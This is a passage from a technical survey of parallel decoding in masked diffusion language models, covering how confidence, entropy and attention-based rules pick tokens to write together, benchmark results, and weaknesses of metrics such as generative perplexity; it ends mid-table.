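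The benchmark limits outputs to 64 tokens. In a supplementary test with 21 to 24 names, LLaDA 1.5 did poorly on most of the list tasks even when decoding one token per step. Parallel decoding also sharply reduced its accuracy at copying, where the total correlation is zero. So in longer outputs, inaccurate marginals can make parallel decoding much less accurate even when the tokens are independent.

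### Ordinary benchmarks and a larger model

The loss of quality looks smaller on standard benchmarks. Kang and colleagues found only slight losses for LLaDA 1.5 on GSM8K, the MATH competition problems and IFEval, which tests instruction following. In a broader comparison, *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Zhong, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested eight diffusion models, some in several sizes, on 58 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, language understanding, programming and tool use. The largest model, LLaDA2-flash, had 100 billion parameters.

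They measured parallelism by dividing the number of tokens by the number of steps that committed at least one. For order they used Kendall's $\tau$, which compares every pair of tokens:

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Here $C$ counts the pairs in which the model committed the left token first, and $D$ those in which it committed the right token first. Strict left-to-right decoding, one token at a time, gives $\tau = 1$. The ferry sentence, written in eight steps, has 26 pairs in reading order and 2 reversed, so $\tau = 0.86$. Written in two steps, it has 15 in order, 1 reversed and 12 ties, so $\tau = 0.5$. Zhong and colleagues wanted to separate order from parallelism, but ties lower $\tau$ even when the model works strictly from left to right. For example, writing the first four words together and then the last four would give only $\tau = 0.57$.

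In LLaDA2-flash, $\tau$ was above 0.8 for mathematics, reasoning and code. The tokens the model generated in parallel were mostly line breaks, punctuation, formatting symbols and stock phrases, which depend little on each other given the context. It also generated correct answers with more parallelism than wrong ones, presumably because it is more confident on problems it can solve.

LLaDA2-flash is semi-autoregressive and commits all tokens above a confidence threshold within each block. The table shows its scores at three block sizes, next to those of an AR model of similar size.

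| Benchmark | Block of 32 | Block of 64 | Block of 128 | Qwen3-Next 80B (AR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 96.4 | 96.1 | 62.9 | 96.4 |
| MATH-500 | 97.6 | 96.4 | 95.0 | 91.5 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 56.7 | 49.6 | 42.9 | 68.6 |
| MMLU | 87.9 | 86.8 | 42.1 | 96.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 42.5 | 42.7 | 18.6 | 61.2 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 82.1 | 74.6 | 50.8 | 95.6 |

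Zhong and colleagues argue that diffusion models trail AR models mainly because parallel decoding ignores the dependence between tokens. Their data support this only in part. The models also differ in training, and a larger block lets the model decode more tokens in parallel but also gives it more freedom over their order. Dependence alone can hardly explain why, with blocks of 128, scores collapse on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, but fall by less than three points on MATH-500, which requires long derivations. Results for openPangu, a 7-billion-parameter model, are mixed too. Switching from threshold decoding in blocks of 32 to one token per step in blocks of 4 raised its score on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, from 18.9 to 67.7, but lowered its MATH-500 score from 48.0 to 36.0.

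Sudoku was an exception to the AR models' lead. Zhong and colleagues trained Dream on just 50 full-size puzzles, and after ten passes through them it solved 80 of 100 new ones. The AR model Qwen3-8B solved 55 after fifty passes. Dream benefits from being able to fill in the cells in any order, and from each Sudoku having only one solution, which makes its total correlation zero.

### The drift back to left-to-right order

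Diffusion language models often generate text almost from left to right, even when they are free to use another order. In *Why Diffusion Language Models Struggle with Truly Parallel (Non-Autoregressive) Decoding?*, Li, Muhtar and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the training data. They argue that web text and worked solutions are sequential, so a model learns to rely on the words to the left, and its most confident prediction is usually the next word.

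To test the first step of this argument, they split texts into segments and had an AR model score each segment twice, once with the earlier segments visible and once with only the prompt. Later segments were much more predictable when the model could see the earlier ones, both in FineWeb (web text) and in OpenR1-Math (long mathematical solutions). In OpenR1-Math, this dependence grew as the reasoning went on.

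When choosing positions by confidence, Dream committed the leftmost remaining mask 92% of the time and LLaDA 73%. Fast-dLLM, a popular method for faster decoding, raised these figures to 94% and 87%, so its speed did not come from abandoning left-to-right order. Fine-tuning on long solutions raised LLaDA's figure from 73% to 81%. When the models were forced to write in random order, their accuracy in mathematics fell sharply.

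This evidence fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since nobody has trained a large diffusion model from scratch on less sequential text. Dream's stronger left-to-right tendency could come from the AR model used to initialize its weights. Li and colleagues also decoded LLaDA block by block, which imposes some left-to-right order.

Their proposed remedy, NAP, changes both the training data and the decoder. A teacher model solves each problem several times independently. Each training example places these solutions side by side, followed by a summary with the correct answer. During generation, the decoder spreads each step's tokens across three solutions, so it writes all three at the same time. Tokens in separate solutions should depend on each other less than neighbouring words do. For comparison, Li and colleagues trained the same models on the same solutions in the usual sequential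 format. The table shows percentage accuracy on GSM8K.

| Tokens per step | Dream, original | Dream, sequential | Dream, NAP | LLaDA, original | LLaDA, sequential | LLaDA, NAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.9 | 78.0 | 83.6 | 66.5 | 83.5 | 84.1 |
| 2 | 58.5 | 66.8 | 79.2 | 62.0 | 82.0 | 82.6 |
| 4 | 35.0 | 46.5 | 60.9 | 46.4 | 54.1 | 56.1 |

With NAP, decoding four tokens per step lowered Dream's score by 22.7 points instead of 31.5, but LLaDA's still fell by 28.0 points, compared with 29.4 without NAP. Part of the benefit probably comes from having several attempts at each problem. With the total length fixed, NAP-trained Dream scored 75.4% with one solution and 83.6% with three. NAP's training data also mattered more than its decoder. At four tokens per step, Dream trained on NAP's data reached 57.4% with ordinary confidence-based decoding, while NAP's decoder made the original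 Dream worse. Li and colleagues trained on about 100,000 examples and present the method as a proof of concept.

The original models' losses are much larger than the slight ones Kang and colleagues found on the same benchmark. The two experiments used different versions of LLaDA and different decoding settings, and Li and colleagues allowed responses of 1,024 tokens. The quality lost to parallel decoding on a given benchmark therefore varies across models and settings.

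### Skipping the uncertain words

Returning to left-to-right order may not be a bad thing. In *The Flexibility Trap*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that free ordering can narrow the range of problems a model can solve. They tested LLaDA, LLaDA 1.5 and Dream at one token per step, so the factorization error was zero and only the order differed. They measured Pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct.

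Free order often did as well as left-to-right order or better with a single attempt per problem, but left-to-right order did better with more attempts. After 1,024 attempts per problem on HumanEval, LLaDA had solved 21.3% of the problems only in left-to-right order and 0.6% only in free order. Larger blocks, which allow more freedom in the order, steadily lowered Pass@k.

Ni and colleagues attribute this to the words that the model postpones. Free decoding tends to skip connectives such as "Therefore" and "Since", where an argument can go several ways, and to fill in easier words further on. By the time the model returns to the gap, the later text has already determined which connective fits, so the model has to justify a direction that was set before the connective was chosen.

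Jeon, Jeon and colleagues (2026) dispute that explanation in *Low-Confidence Remasking Traps Flexibility*. They blame low-confidence remasking, LLaDA's usual decoding rule, because it draws a token at every masked position before comparing the positions. It keeps a less likely token only if no likelier one was drawn at another position. If each of $m$ positions has the same distribution, with probability $c$ for its top token, the rule commits a token other than the top one with probability $(1-c)^m$. With $c = 0.1$ and 128 masks, this probability is about one in 700,000, whereas ordinary sampling would choose such a token 90% of the time.

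The alternative rule first picks the position where the model is most confident, then draws a token there. In LLaDA, at a high sampling temperature (a setting that makes unlikely tokens more common), this raised the share of committed tokens that were not the model's first choice from 0.7% to 37.6%. At a more moderate temperature, it brought Pass@k up to the level of left-to-right decoding. The rule still postpones uncertain words, so postponing them cannot be the main reason for the lost coverage. Starting with the most uncertain position and then applying the same rule even beat left-to-right decoding.

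Left-to-right generation still proved useful in training. Ni and colleagues trained LLaDA with reinforcement learning on answers it wrote from left to right, then let it decode in parallel as before. The trained model's lead over the original on MBPP grew from 10.6 points at one token per step to 25.5 points at about five. This may be because the training concentrated probability on fewer answers, which would reduce the dependence between tokens that parallel decoding ignores.

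### What the usual measures miss

Accuracy on mathematics or programming tasks usually depends only on the final answer or on whether the code runs, so it can miss garbled intermediate steps. A low score can also come from lack of knowledge or formatting errors rather than incoherence. Dream scored 9.6% on GSM8K under the strict answer matching of Zhong and colleagues, but 68.9% in the experiments of Li and colleagues. Measures of similarity to a reference text can miss incoherence too. In ParallelBench, ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap, and BERTScore, which compares meaning, fell only mildly as parallelism increased, even though the grammar of the same texts got worse.

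For free text without a correct answer, researchers often use generative perplexity. A second model, typically an AR model such as GPT-2, scores the generated text:

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p_{\text{ref}}(x^i\mid x^1,\dots,x^{i-1})\Big).$$

A low value means that the text was predictable to the second model. "New Angeles" should raise the value, but repetition lowers it, because a phrase that has already appeared is easy to predict. *Perplexity from PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (2022) showed this by repeating parts of ordinary texts. Repetition can also make a decoder look fast. Zhong and colleagues found that LLaDA2-flash outputs stuck in a loop had five to seven times the normal parallelism.

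According to *Generative Frontiers* (2026), researchers therefore began to also report unigram entropy, which measures how varied a text's words are. This measure exposes extreme repetition but ignores word order, so scrambling a text doesn't change its entropy. In *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026), Franca and Tong built four text generators that required no training and were designed to produce incoherent text. The generators matched or beat trained diffusion models on generative perplexity while keeping unigram entropy in a normal range.

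Average scores can also conceal bad text when two kinds of failure offset each other. *Open CDLM* (2026) combined 205 repetitive texts with 307 texts stitched together from unrelated passages. The repetitive texts had low perplexity and low entropy, while the stitched texts had high values of both. The combined set had 25.3% lower perplexity than the reference texts and almost the same entropy.

Both measures score each text separately, so they also fail to detect when a model keeps producing the same few texts. *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* (2026) proves that a generator with only two different outputs can always achieve the best possible trade-off between the two measures. MAUVE, which compares a set of generated texts with a set of human ones, detected such collapse in the *Open CDLM* experiments, but its response to other kinds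 of damage depended on the text.

Diversity doesn't measure coherence either, since the stitched texts were more varied than the originals. Pass@k doesn't reward variety alone, because at least one answer has to be correct. But it doesn't depend on the quality of the other answers, so a model that writes nonsense 99 times out of 100 can still have a high Pass@k if $k$ is large enough.

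## Choosing tokens by the model's confidence

The simplest way to reduce incoherence is to commit only the tokens that the model is almost sure of. If one token is overwhelmingly likely at a position, seeing the neighbouring words first would rarely change the choice, so the model loses little by writing all such tokens at once. The model therefore writes more tokens per step where the text is more predictable. Such rules work on an existing model without further training.

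### A fixed threshold

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fast-dLLM*, introduced what has become the standard version. It decodes the response block by block, and each step works as follows:

1. Run the network once and read the confidence at every masked position in the current block.
2. Commit the most likely token wherever the confidence is at least 0.9.
3. If no position qualifies, commit the single most confident one, so that decoding never stalls.
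4. Repeat until the block is full, then move to the next.

Fast-dLLM also keeps an approximate KV cache for text outside the current block and refreshes the cache after each block. The cache reduces the computation in each pass, and the threshold reduces the number of passes.

To justify the threshold, Wu and colleagues proved a theorem about greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely option. Suppose a step commits $n$ tokens, each with a probability above $1-\varepsilon$. If

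$$(n+1)\,\varepsilon \le 1,$$

these tokens are also the most probable combination under the joint distribution, and greedy decoding gives the same result in parallel as one token at a time.

The proof compares the joint probability of the chosen combination with that of any other. Each position differs from its chosen token with probability below $\varepsilon$, so the probability that at least one position differs is below $n\varepsilon$, and the chosen combination has a joint probability above $1-n\varepsilon$. Any other combination contains at least one of the unlikely tokens, so its probability is below $\varepsilon$. The chosen combination is therefore the most probable if $1-n\varepsilon \ge \varepsilon$, which is the condition above. The same comparison works at each step of one-at-a-time decoding, in any order.

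With a threshold of 0.9, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and the theorem covers up to nine tokens. Decoding ten at once can fail, for example when the task is to replace one random name in a list of ten. If the marginals are exact and each name is one token, every old name has a probability of 0.9, so all ten pass the threshold and the decoder wrongly copies the list unchanged. With nine names, the probability is only 0.89, so the decoder writes one name at a time and succeeds.

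The threshold rule doesn't enforce this limit, so Wu and colleagues also tested a "factor" rule. It commits the $n$ most confident positions, using the largest $n$ for which $(n+1)(1-c_{(n)})$ stays below a chosen factor, where $c_{(n)}$ is the $n$-th highest confidence. A factor of 1 matches the theorem. With caching, switching from the threshold rule to the factor rule raised LLaDA's speed on GSM8K from 54.4 to 78.5 tokens per second and lowered its accuracy from 78.5% to 77.5%.

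The theorem is much weaker for decoders that draw tokens at random. Wu and colleagues bound the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, by $(3n-1)\varepsilon/2$. For nine tokens, each with confidence 0.9, the bound is 1.3, which is uninformative because the distance can never exceed 1. The theorem also assumes that all the model's predictions come from one consistent joint distribution, which they acknowledge is only approximately true.

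The table shows accuracy (%) and speed for LLaDA with responses of up to 256 tokens. Speed-ups are in tokens per second, relative to writing one token per step without a cache.

| Benchmark | One token per step | Threshold 0.9 | Speed-up | Threshold and cache | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 79.2 | 2.5× | 78.5 | 8.1× |
| MATH | 33.5 | 33.4 | 2.7× | 33.2 | 5.7× |
| HumanEval | 41.5 | 43.9 | 3.3× | 43.3 | 3.7× |
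| MBPP | 29.4 | 28.4 | 4.1× | 28.2 | 7.5× |
| IFEval | 57.1 | 57.1 | 2.0× | 54.0 | 2.3× |

On GSM8K, the threshold let LLaDA write an average of 3.25 tokens per step. Lowering it to 0.5 raised the average to 7.01, but low thresholds reduce accuracy. *Reliable Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.6 reduced LLaDA's score from 43.3% to 27.4% on HumanEval and from 40.2% to 24.8% on MBPP.

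Fast-dLLM's best-known figure, a speed-up of 27.6 times, comes from GSM8K with 1,024 positions for each response. The baseline took 266 seconds per response at 0.7 tokens per second, so its answers were only about 190 tokens long. The baseline spent most of its 1,024 steps on positions after the end of the answer. Much of the speed-up therefore comes from filling these positions quickly.

### A limit on entropy

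Ben-Hamu, Gat and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated Sampling from Masked Diffusion Models via Entropy Bounded Unmasking*, used an upper limit on total correlation to decide how many tokens to write. The limit follows from the fact that several tokens together are at least as uncertain as any one of them. For any position $j$ in the set $R$,

$$H(X_R) = H(X_j) + H(X_{R\setminus j}\mid X_j) \ge H(X_j),$$

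because the second entropy cannot be negative. This holds in particular for the most uncertain position. Total correlation is the sum of the separate entropies minus $H(X_R)$, so

$$\mathrm{TC}(X_R) \le \sum_{i\in R} H(X_i) - \max_{i\in R} H(X_i).$$

For "New York" and "Los Angeles", the bound is $1+1-1 = 1$ bit, which equals the total correlation. The bound equals the total correlation whenever the most uncertain token determines all the others.

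At each step, the entropy-bounded sampler sorts the masked positions, for example by confidence, and writes as many from the top as it can while keeping the bound below a limit $\gamma$. Suppose four positions each have two possible tokens and a confidence of 0.9. Each has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the bound for all four is 1.41 bits. Fast-dLLM would write all four together. With $\gamma = 0.1$ nats, or 0.14 bits, the entropy-bounded sampler would write only one.

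In other cases the entropy rule is more permissive. If ten tokens are equally likely at one position and the other positions are certain, the bound is zero, because tokens that are certain cannot depend on the uncertain one. The sampler can fill all the positions at once, whereas a 0.9 threshold would delay the uncertain one. But the bound relies on the model's own entropies, so it holds only where the marginals are accurate.

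Ben-Hamu and colleagues found that the measured speed-up depended on how they counted forward passes. On MBPP, with 512 positions per response, their sampler reduced Dream's passes from 512 to 85, a factor of 6.0, while accuracy fell from 58.8% to 58.0%. But the answers were only about 50 tokens long, and counting only the passes needed to complete them reduced the factor to 4.0. With blocks of 64, which kept the model from working far beyond the answer, the passes fell from 65 to 21, a factor of 3.05, with almost no loss of accuracy. They therefore put the gain at two to three times.

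They also trained small models on logic puzzles. On Sudoku grids written as 89 tokens, the sampler kept nearly full accuracy with an average of 10 to 15 passes. On mazes, its accuracy dropped sharply only below five passes, while the accuracy of samplers that wrote a fixed number of tokens per step was already falling at around ten.

### Waiting for predictions to settle

A confident prediction can still change as more of the text becomes visible, so *KLASS* (Kim, Hong et al., 2025) adds a test of stability. It commits a token only if the model's confidence exceeds one threshold and the KL divergence between successive predictions at that position has stayed below another over the last few steps. If no tokens pass both tests, KLASS commits the most confident ones instead.

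The table gives accuracy (%) with the average number of steps in brackets. Decoding one token per step always took 256 steps.

| Model and benchmark | One token per step | Threshold 0.9 | KLASS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, MATH | 31.4 | 31.6 (96) | 33.8 (129) |
| LLaDA, GSM8K | 75.1 | 75.2 (74) | 76.5 (99) |
| LLaDA, HumanEval | 39.6 | 37.8 (54) | 40.9 (92) |
| LLaDA, MBPP | 46.7 | 47.1 (85) | 47.9 (120) |
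| Dream, MATH | 38.0 | 41.8 (95) | 43.2 (150) |
| Dream, GSM8K | 79.6 | 73.7 (75) | 79.4 (156) |
| Dream, HumanEval | 58.5 | 50.0 (52) | 59.4 (75) |
| Dream, MBPP | 63.8 | 57.6 (72) | 64.6 (111) |

KLASS was more accurate than the plain threshold in all eight settings, but it took 1.3 to 2.1 times as many steps. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether a stricter confidence threshold would have been as accurate at the same speed. KLASS adds negligible computation per step, and Kim and colleagues measured speed-ups of up to 2.78 times over decoding one token per step.

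Kim and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to wait. If a well-trained model favours a wrong token now but would no longer favour it once the rest of the text is in place, its prediction must change at some point. They prove a lower bound on the average change per step, but the bound shrinks with the square of the number of steps. Over 45 or more steps, it is below 0.001, the smallest stability threshold in their reasoning tests, so a wrong prediction could change slowly enough to pass as stable.

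### What marginals cannot show

All these rules choose positions using the marginals. Webb and colleagues prove that no such rule can establish that a group of uncertain tokens is independent. For any group with at least two undetermined positions, they construct two joint distributions with identical marginals. The tokens are independent in one distribution, but in the other they depend on each other in a way that makes some combinations impossible.

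Suppose a ferry company's website gives a departure time and a pier. The time is noon with probability 0.9 and dusk with probability 0.1, and the pier is 1 with probability 0.9 and 2 with probability 0.1. Both columns of the table fit these marginal probabilities.

| Time and pier | Independent | Entangled |
|---|---|---|
| Noon, pier 1 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Noon, pier 2 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Dusk, pier 1 | 0.09 | 0 |
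| Dusk, pier 2 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

In the second column, each mixed pair has 0.09 less probability than in the first, and each of the other two pairs has 0.09 more. The total probability of each time and each pier is unchanged, so a rule that uses only the marginals must treat the two cases alike. The general proof applies the same shift to any two undetermined positions, moving just enough probability to make one pair impossible. The theorem also covers rules that compare marginals from several passes, such as KLASS.

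Webb and colleagues point out that a scheduler trained on the data could avoid the theorem's limit, since its weights can store information about which tokens go together. The same is true of methods that estimate dependence from other signals, such as dependency graphs built from the network's attention, or that check a draft with further passes, as in plan-verify-fill. These methods still make errors if they draw dependent tokens separately.

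The theorem implies that a rule based on marginals can safely decode positions together only if they are already certain. Webb and colleagues worked out a schedule for their ScanAndAdd task that does this and writes all other tokens one at a time. It needs 19.1 steps on average for 25 tokens, a speed-up of only 1.31 times.

### Valid samples from the wrong distribution

A sampler whose texts are all valid can still get the distribution wrong, just as a loaded die that shows only threes and fours still gives valid rolls. This hardly matters to someone who wants one correct answer to a mathematics problem, but it does when the texts need to represent the full range of possibilities, for instance as synthetic training data.

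ScanAndAdd makes the difference measurable because its exact distribution is known. Its nine digits are independent until the answer is written, so the model could safely write all nine at once at the start, but each has a confidence of only 0.10. The ten commands depend on one another because exactly two must be additions, yet each has a confidence of 0.80.

Ranking positions by confidence therefore puts the commands and the answer first and the digits last. By then, two of the digits usually depend on each other, because they must add up to the answer already chosen. Confidence also depends on how the task is written. Giving each command five interchangeable symbols lowers the model's confidence from 0.80 to 0.16 without changing the total correlation.

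Webb and colleagues generated 2,000 texts with a trained model that chose positions by confidence and could rewrite them. At one setting, every text was valid and no two were the same, but the token frequencies differed from those in the training data. The total variation distance was about 0.157, 29 times the noise floor of 0.0054 measured between independent samples of the training data. When the same model used a hand-set order that wrote the digits together, then the commands one at a time, then the answer, the distance fell to the noise floor, and between 98.7% and 99.6% of the texts were correct.

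The 29-fold gap reflects more than the damage from parallel decoding, because it comes from a run at a temperature of 0.5, which by itself makes likely tokens more common. At a temperature of 1, which Webb and colleagues used for the hand-set orders, the smallest distance with confidence ranking was about 16 times the floor. They also tested orders in which the model wrote the digits and commands one at a time, choosing each position by confidence. The distances for these orders were also about 29 times the floor, even though writing one token per step involves no factorization error.

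The cause may be the bias that Jeon and colleagues described in LLaDA's usual decoding rule. The rule would repeatedly favour any digit to which the network assigns a slightly too high probability.

Comparing token frequencies can also fail to detect lost dependence between tokens. If all ten commands were drawn separately from their exact marginals, the average frequency of additions would be correct, even though about 70% of the texts would contain the wrong number of additions. The experiment shows that valid output is poor evidence of a correct distribution, but counting broken rules is a more direct test for the incoherence that parallel decoding causes.

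### How much the entropy bound predicts

A decoder may not need to prove that tokens are independent if it can keep the possible harm small. In the ferry example, greedy decoding writes "noon, pier 1", the most likely pair in both columns. If the decoder instead drew the two words at random in the entangled case, it would produce an impossible pair 18% of the time. If the confidences were 0.99 instead of 0.9, this rate would fall to 2%, and the total correlation would fall from 0.47 to 0.08 bits.

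Small errors can still add up over a long text. If each pass is limited to 0.1 nats, 21 passes can add up to a total correlation of 2.1 nats, or about 3 bits, even when the marginals are accurate.

Asadov and colleagues tested how well the marginals alone predict their estimates of total correlation for four-token blocks of ordinary text, using the base and instruction-tuned versions of LLaDA and Dream-Coder. For three of the four models, the best predictor had a typical error of 0.74 to 1.17 bits. If total correlation were equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and the entropy bound, the expected error would be 1.8 to 3.7 times as large.

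Most of this accuracy came from the bound itself. When the bound exceeded one bit, total correlation was typically about half of it. For the base version of LLaDA, multiplying the bound by a single constant worked about as well as the best of 40 more complex predictors.

An error of one bit is still as large as the entire dependence between the words in "New York" and "Los Angeles". But the median bound for these blocks ranged from 1.3 to 10.8 bits, depending on the model and on how much of the text was visible. For an entropy-bounded sampler with a limit of 0.14 bits, the bound rules out a one-bit error, provided the marginals are accurate. The results support using low entropy to limit the error, but they also suggest that a decoder able to measure dependence could often write more tokens at once with the same error.

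Asadov and colleagues also compared six rules that decoders use. Rules that averaged or summed over all positions in a block always tracked total correlation better than those that used only the least certain position, as Fast-dLLM's threshold does. For the base version of LLaDA, with all later text masked, the rank correlation with total correlation was −0.94 for summed entropy, −0.89 for average confidence and −0.78 for the lowest confidence, where −1 is perfect.

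This advantage doesn't reliably carry over to finished answers. In tests by He and colleagues, the entropy-bounded sampler scored higher than the threshold on GSM8K with LLaDA (79.2% against 76.4%) but lower on HumanEval with Dream (56.7% against 60.4%). It needed more passes in both cases.

The instruction-tuned Dream-Coder was an exception in the study by Asadov and colleagues, with typical errors of 1.6 and 1.8 bits, mainly because of its results on prose. Its predictions on prose depended heavily on the order in which it received the tokens, so they did not fit any single joint distribution. The estimate then no longer measures what is lost by writing tokens together.

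### Uncertainty earlier in the text

A model can have low entropy at a position before it has worked out what the token there depends on. He et al. found that when LLaDA and Dream can write anywhere in the response, their confidence is high near both ends. The end is predictable partly because answers follow a standard format, so the model may fix a final number before it has done the calculation. In one test, filling in the answer last raised accuracy from 57.0% to 62.3%. Requiring the numbers in each calculation to be filled in before its result raised accuracy further, to 72.0%.

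To study this more closely, He and colleagues took 2,000 correct worked solutions to arithmetic problems. They masked the final answer together with 4, 8, 16 or 32 digits of the working, using 16 different patterns for each number of masks, and had the model predict the answer in one pass. For each problem, they compared the five patterns whose hidden digits had the lowest total entropy with the five whose hidden digits had the highest.

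Error rates were 17.3 to 29.9 percentage points higher with the high-entropy patterns, depending on the model and the number of masks. With 32 digits hidden, LLaDA's error rate rose from 10.5% to 39.0%. The comparison includes only problems that the model got right with some patterns and wrong with others, so the effect would be smaller across all problems. He and colleagues didn't match the patterns for the model's confidence in the answer or for the distance between the masks and the answer.

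They used this result in a decoder called Reliable Parallel Decoding (RPD), which chooses tokens in two stages. It first selects as candidates all predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9. A prediction with a confidence between 0.6 and 0.9 qualifies only if the last several layers of the network favour the same token and its probability has not dropped much from its peak. Among Dream's predictions with confidence between 0.6 and 0.7, 26.5% were wrong when at least the last two layers agreed, but only 4.6% when at least the last ten did.

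RPD then goes through the candidates from left to right. It commits the candidate at position $i$ only if

$$\sum_{j<i,\; j\ \text{stays masked}} H(X_j) \le 4\ \text{nats}.$$

The sum covers all earlier positions that will still be masked after this step. RPD therefore delays a confident final answer while much of the working is uncertain, but it can commit the answer in the same step as the last few numbers. If no candidate passes, RPD commits the most confident of the first 32 masked positions.

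The table compares accuracy on GSM8K (%), forward passes and tokens per second, all without caching.

| Decoding rule | LLaDA accuracy | Passes | Speed | Dream accuracy | Passes | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token per step | 76.5 | 256 | 10.5 | 81.4 | 256 | 9.0 |
| Threshold 0.9, no blocks | 54.6 | 88 | 28.7 | 35.6 | 106 | 1.7 |
| Threshold 0.9, blocks of 32 | 76.4 | 77 | 35.6 | 81.7 | 76 | 30.0 |
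| Entropy bound, blocks of 32 | 79.2 | 89 | 30.7 | 81.4 | 89 | 25.5 |
| RPD, no blocks | 78.9 | 72 | 35.3 | 81.8 | 82 | 24.6 |

Without blocks, accuracy with the plain threshold fell by more than 20 points on LLaDA and more than 45 on Dream. Dream often committed end-of-text tokens early, which cut its answers short. Fast-dLLM's good results thus depend on its blocks as well as its threshold. The limit on earlier uncertainty restored accuracy without blocks. Even without the test across layers, it reached 78.9% on LLaDA and 81.9% on Dream. Adding that test mainly reduced the number of passes.

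Compared with the threshold in blocks, RPD was more accurate in seven of eight combinations of model and benchmark, but faster in only two. Most of the accuracy gains were below one percentage point, and on HumanEval each model solved just one more problem out of 164. RPD also does not directly limit the dependence between tokens it writes together. It treats candidates committed in the same step as settled context for one another, so it does more to prevent premature answers than to prevent garbled names.

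## Choosing tokens by measured dependence

Marginals don't show which tokens depend on each other, so several decoders estimate how strongly the masked positions influence each other and fill positions in the same step only if that influence is weak. They still sample each token separately, unlike models with joint outputs.

*Neural Estimation of Pairwise Mutual Information in Masked Discrete Sequence Models* (2026) gives a Sudoku example of such influence. In one grid, the 1 in the bottom row could go in only two cells, and the model's predictions for these cells had a mutual information of 0.44 nats.

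### A graph of six blanks

Dependence can be drawn as a graph, with a node for each masked position and an edge between positions that influence each other directly. Take the sentence

"▢₁ ▢₂ flew to ▢₃ ▢₄ and paid ▢₅ ▢₆."

Suppose the traveller is Ada Lovelace or Alan Turing, the city is New York, Los Angeles or Buenos Aires, and the fare is 900 dollars or 900,000 pesos. The graph has four edges. Blanks 1 and 2 form a name (1–2), blanks 3 and 4 form a city (3–4), the city determines the currency (4–6), and the currency determines the amount (5–6). The city and the amount share no edge because the city adds no information about the amount once the currency is known.

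The table shows which blanks each step may write under two rules.

| Step | No edge between blanks written together | No path through empty blanks between them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 4, 5 | 1, 6 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 6 | 2, 3, 5 |
| 3 | | 4 |

The looser rule finishes in two steps but can fail. Blanks 4 and 5 have no edge between them, but they depend on each other through blank 6, which is still empty. The decoder may write "York" and "900,000" in the first step, and then neither currency fits. The stricter rule needs a third step but has no factorization error if the marginals are exact.

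### Testing with extra forward passes

The most direct test of influence is to write a token provisionally and run the network again. Testing every masked position separately would take as many passes as there are masks. Azangulov, Pandeva and colleagues (2025), in *Parallel Sampling from Masked Diffusion Models via Conditional Independence Testing*, reduced the number to about its logarithm with a sampler called PUNT. Each step works as follows:

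1. Run the network, draw a candidate token for every masked position, and rank the positions by confidence.
2. Number the ranks in binary, starting from zero.
3. For the first binary digit, provisionally write the candidates whose digit is 0 and run the network again.
4. Drop every position whose digit is 1 and whose prediction has changed by more than a set KL divergence.
5. Repeat for each further digit, using only the positions that remain, then commit their candidates.

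Any two positions differ in at least one digit, so if both survive, PUNT has tested one of them with the other in place. The most confident position's digits are all zeros, so PUNT never drops it.

Suppose the confidence ranking of the six blanks is 4, 1, 6, 2, 3, 5. The first round provisionally writes blanks 4, 1, 6 and 2 and drops 3 and 5. The second round writes 4 and 1 and drops 6 and 2. The third round writes 4 and keeps 1, so PUNT commits blanks 4 and 1. If blank 4 is "York", the city and currency are now certain, and the next step can write all four remaining blanks. The two steps take seven forward passes, four for the first and three for the second, while writing one word at a time would take six. With 256 masks, a step takes nine passes, so PUNT saves computation only if it commits more than nine tokens per step.

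PUNT tests for independence using only the tokens it is about to write, not every token that could appear in those positions, which Azangulov and colleagues call contextual independence. The method also assumes that if a group of tokens leaves a prediction unchanged, every part of the group does too. Two tokens whose effects on a prediction cancel out would violate this assumption. Azangulov and colleagues defend it by noting that a position that barely attends to a group also barely attends to each of its members.

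The results depend on the length of the text. On IFEval, with room for 1,024 tokens, PUNT's accuracy was up to 16% higher than that of the other samplers, including one that wrote a single token per step. On GSM8K, HumanEval and MBPP, with 512 tokens, PUNT led for a given number of decoding steps but was only competitive for a given number of forward passes. None of the samplers used blocks, which confidence rules often need, so the comparison may favour PUNT.

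### Reading dependence from attention

In a Transformer, each position gathers information from the others, and attention weights set how much it takes from each. The network computes these weights anyway, so a decoder can use them without an extra pass. Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *DAPD*, average the weights over all heads in the last 30% of layers and score each pair of masked positions by

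$$s_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{2}(a_{ij}+a_{ji}),$$

where $a_{ij}$ is the attention from position $i$ to position $j$. Pairs above a threshold get an edge. DAPD then ranks the positions by the sum of their scores multiplied by their confidence. It goes down this list and selects every position that has no edge to one already selected.

Starting with the best-connected positions breaks up the graph, which lets later steps write more tokens. With the six blanks ranked by number of edges and ties broken from left to right, this procedure produces the two-step schedule in the table above. Once fewer than half of the positions are masked, DAPD also uses a confidence threshold of 0.9.

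To check whether attention reveals dependence, Kim and colleagues trained 30 small models on sequences with a known dependence graph. Each sequence had five random digits from 0 to 2, followed by the four sums of neighbouring digits, modulo 3. Attention from the last two of the eight layers gave a true edge a higher score than a non-edge about 93% of the time, compared with 73% for the first layer alone.

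The next table compares DAPD with Fast-dLLM's 0.9 threshold on LLaDA, showing accuracy (%) with the average number of steps in brackets. Kim and colleagues suppressed early end-of-text tokens when they ran the threshold without blocks.

| Benchmark | Threshold, four blocks | Threshold, no blocks | DAPD, no blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
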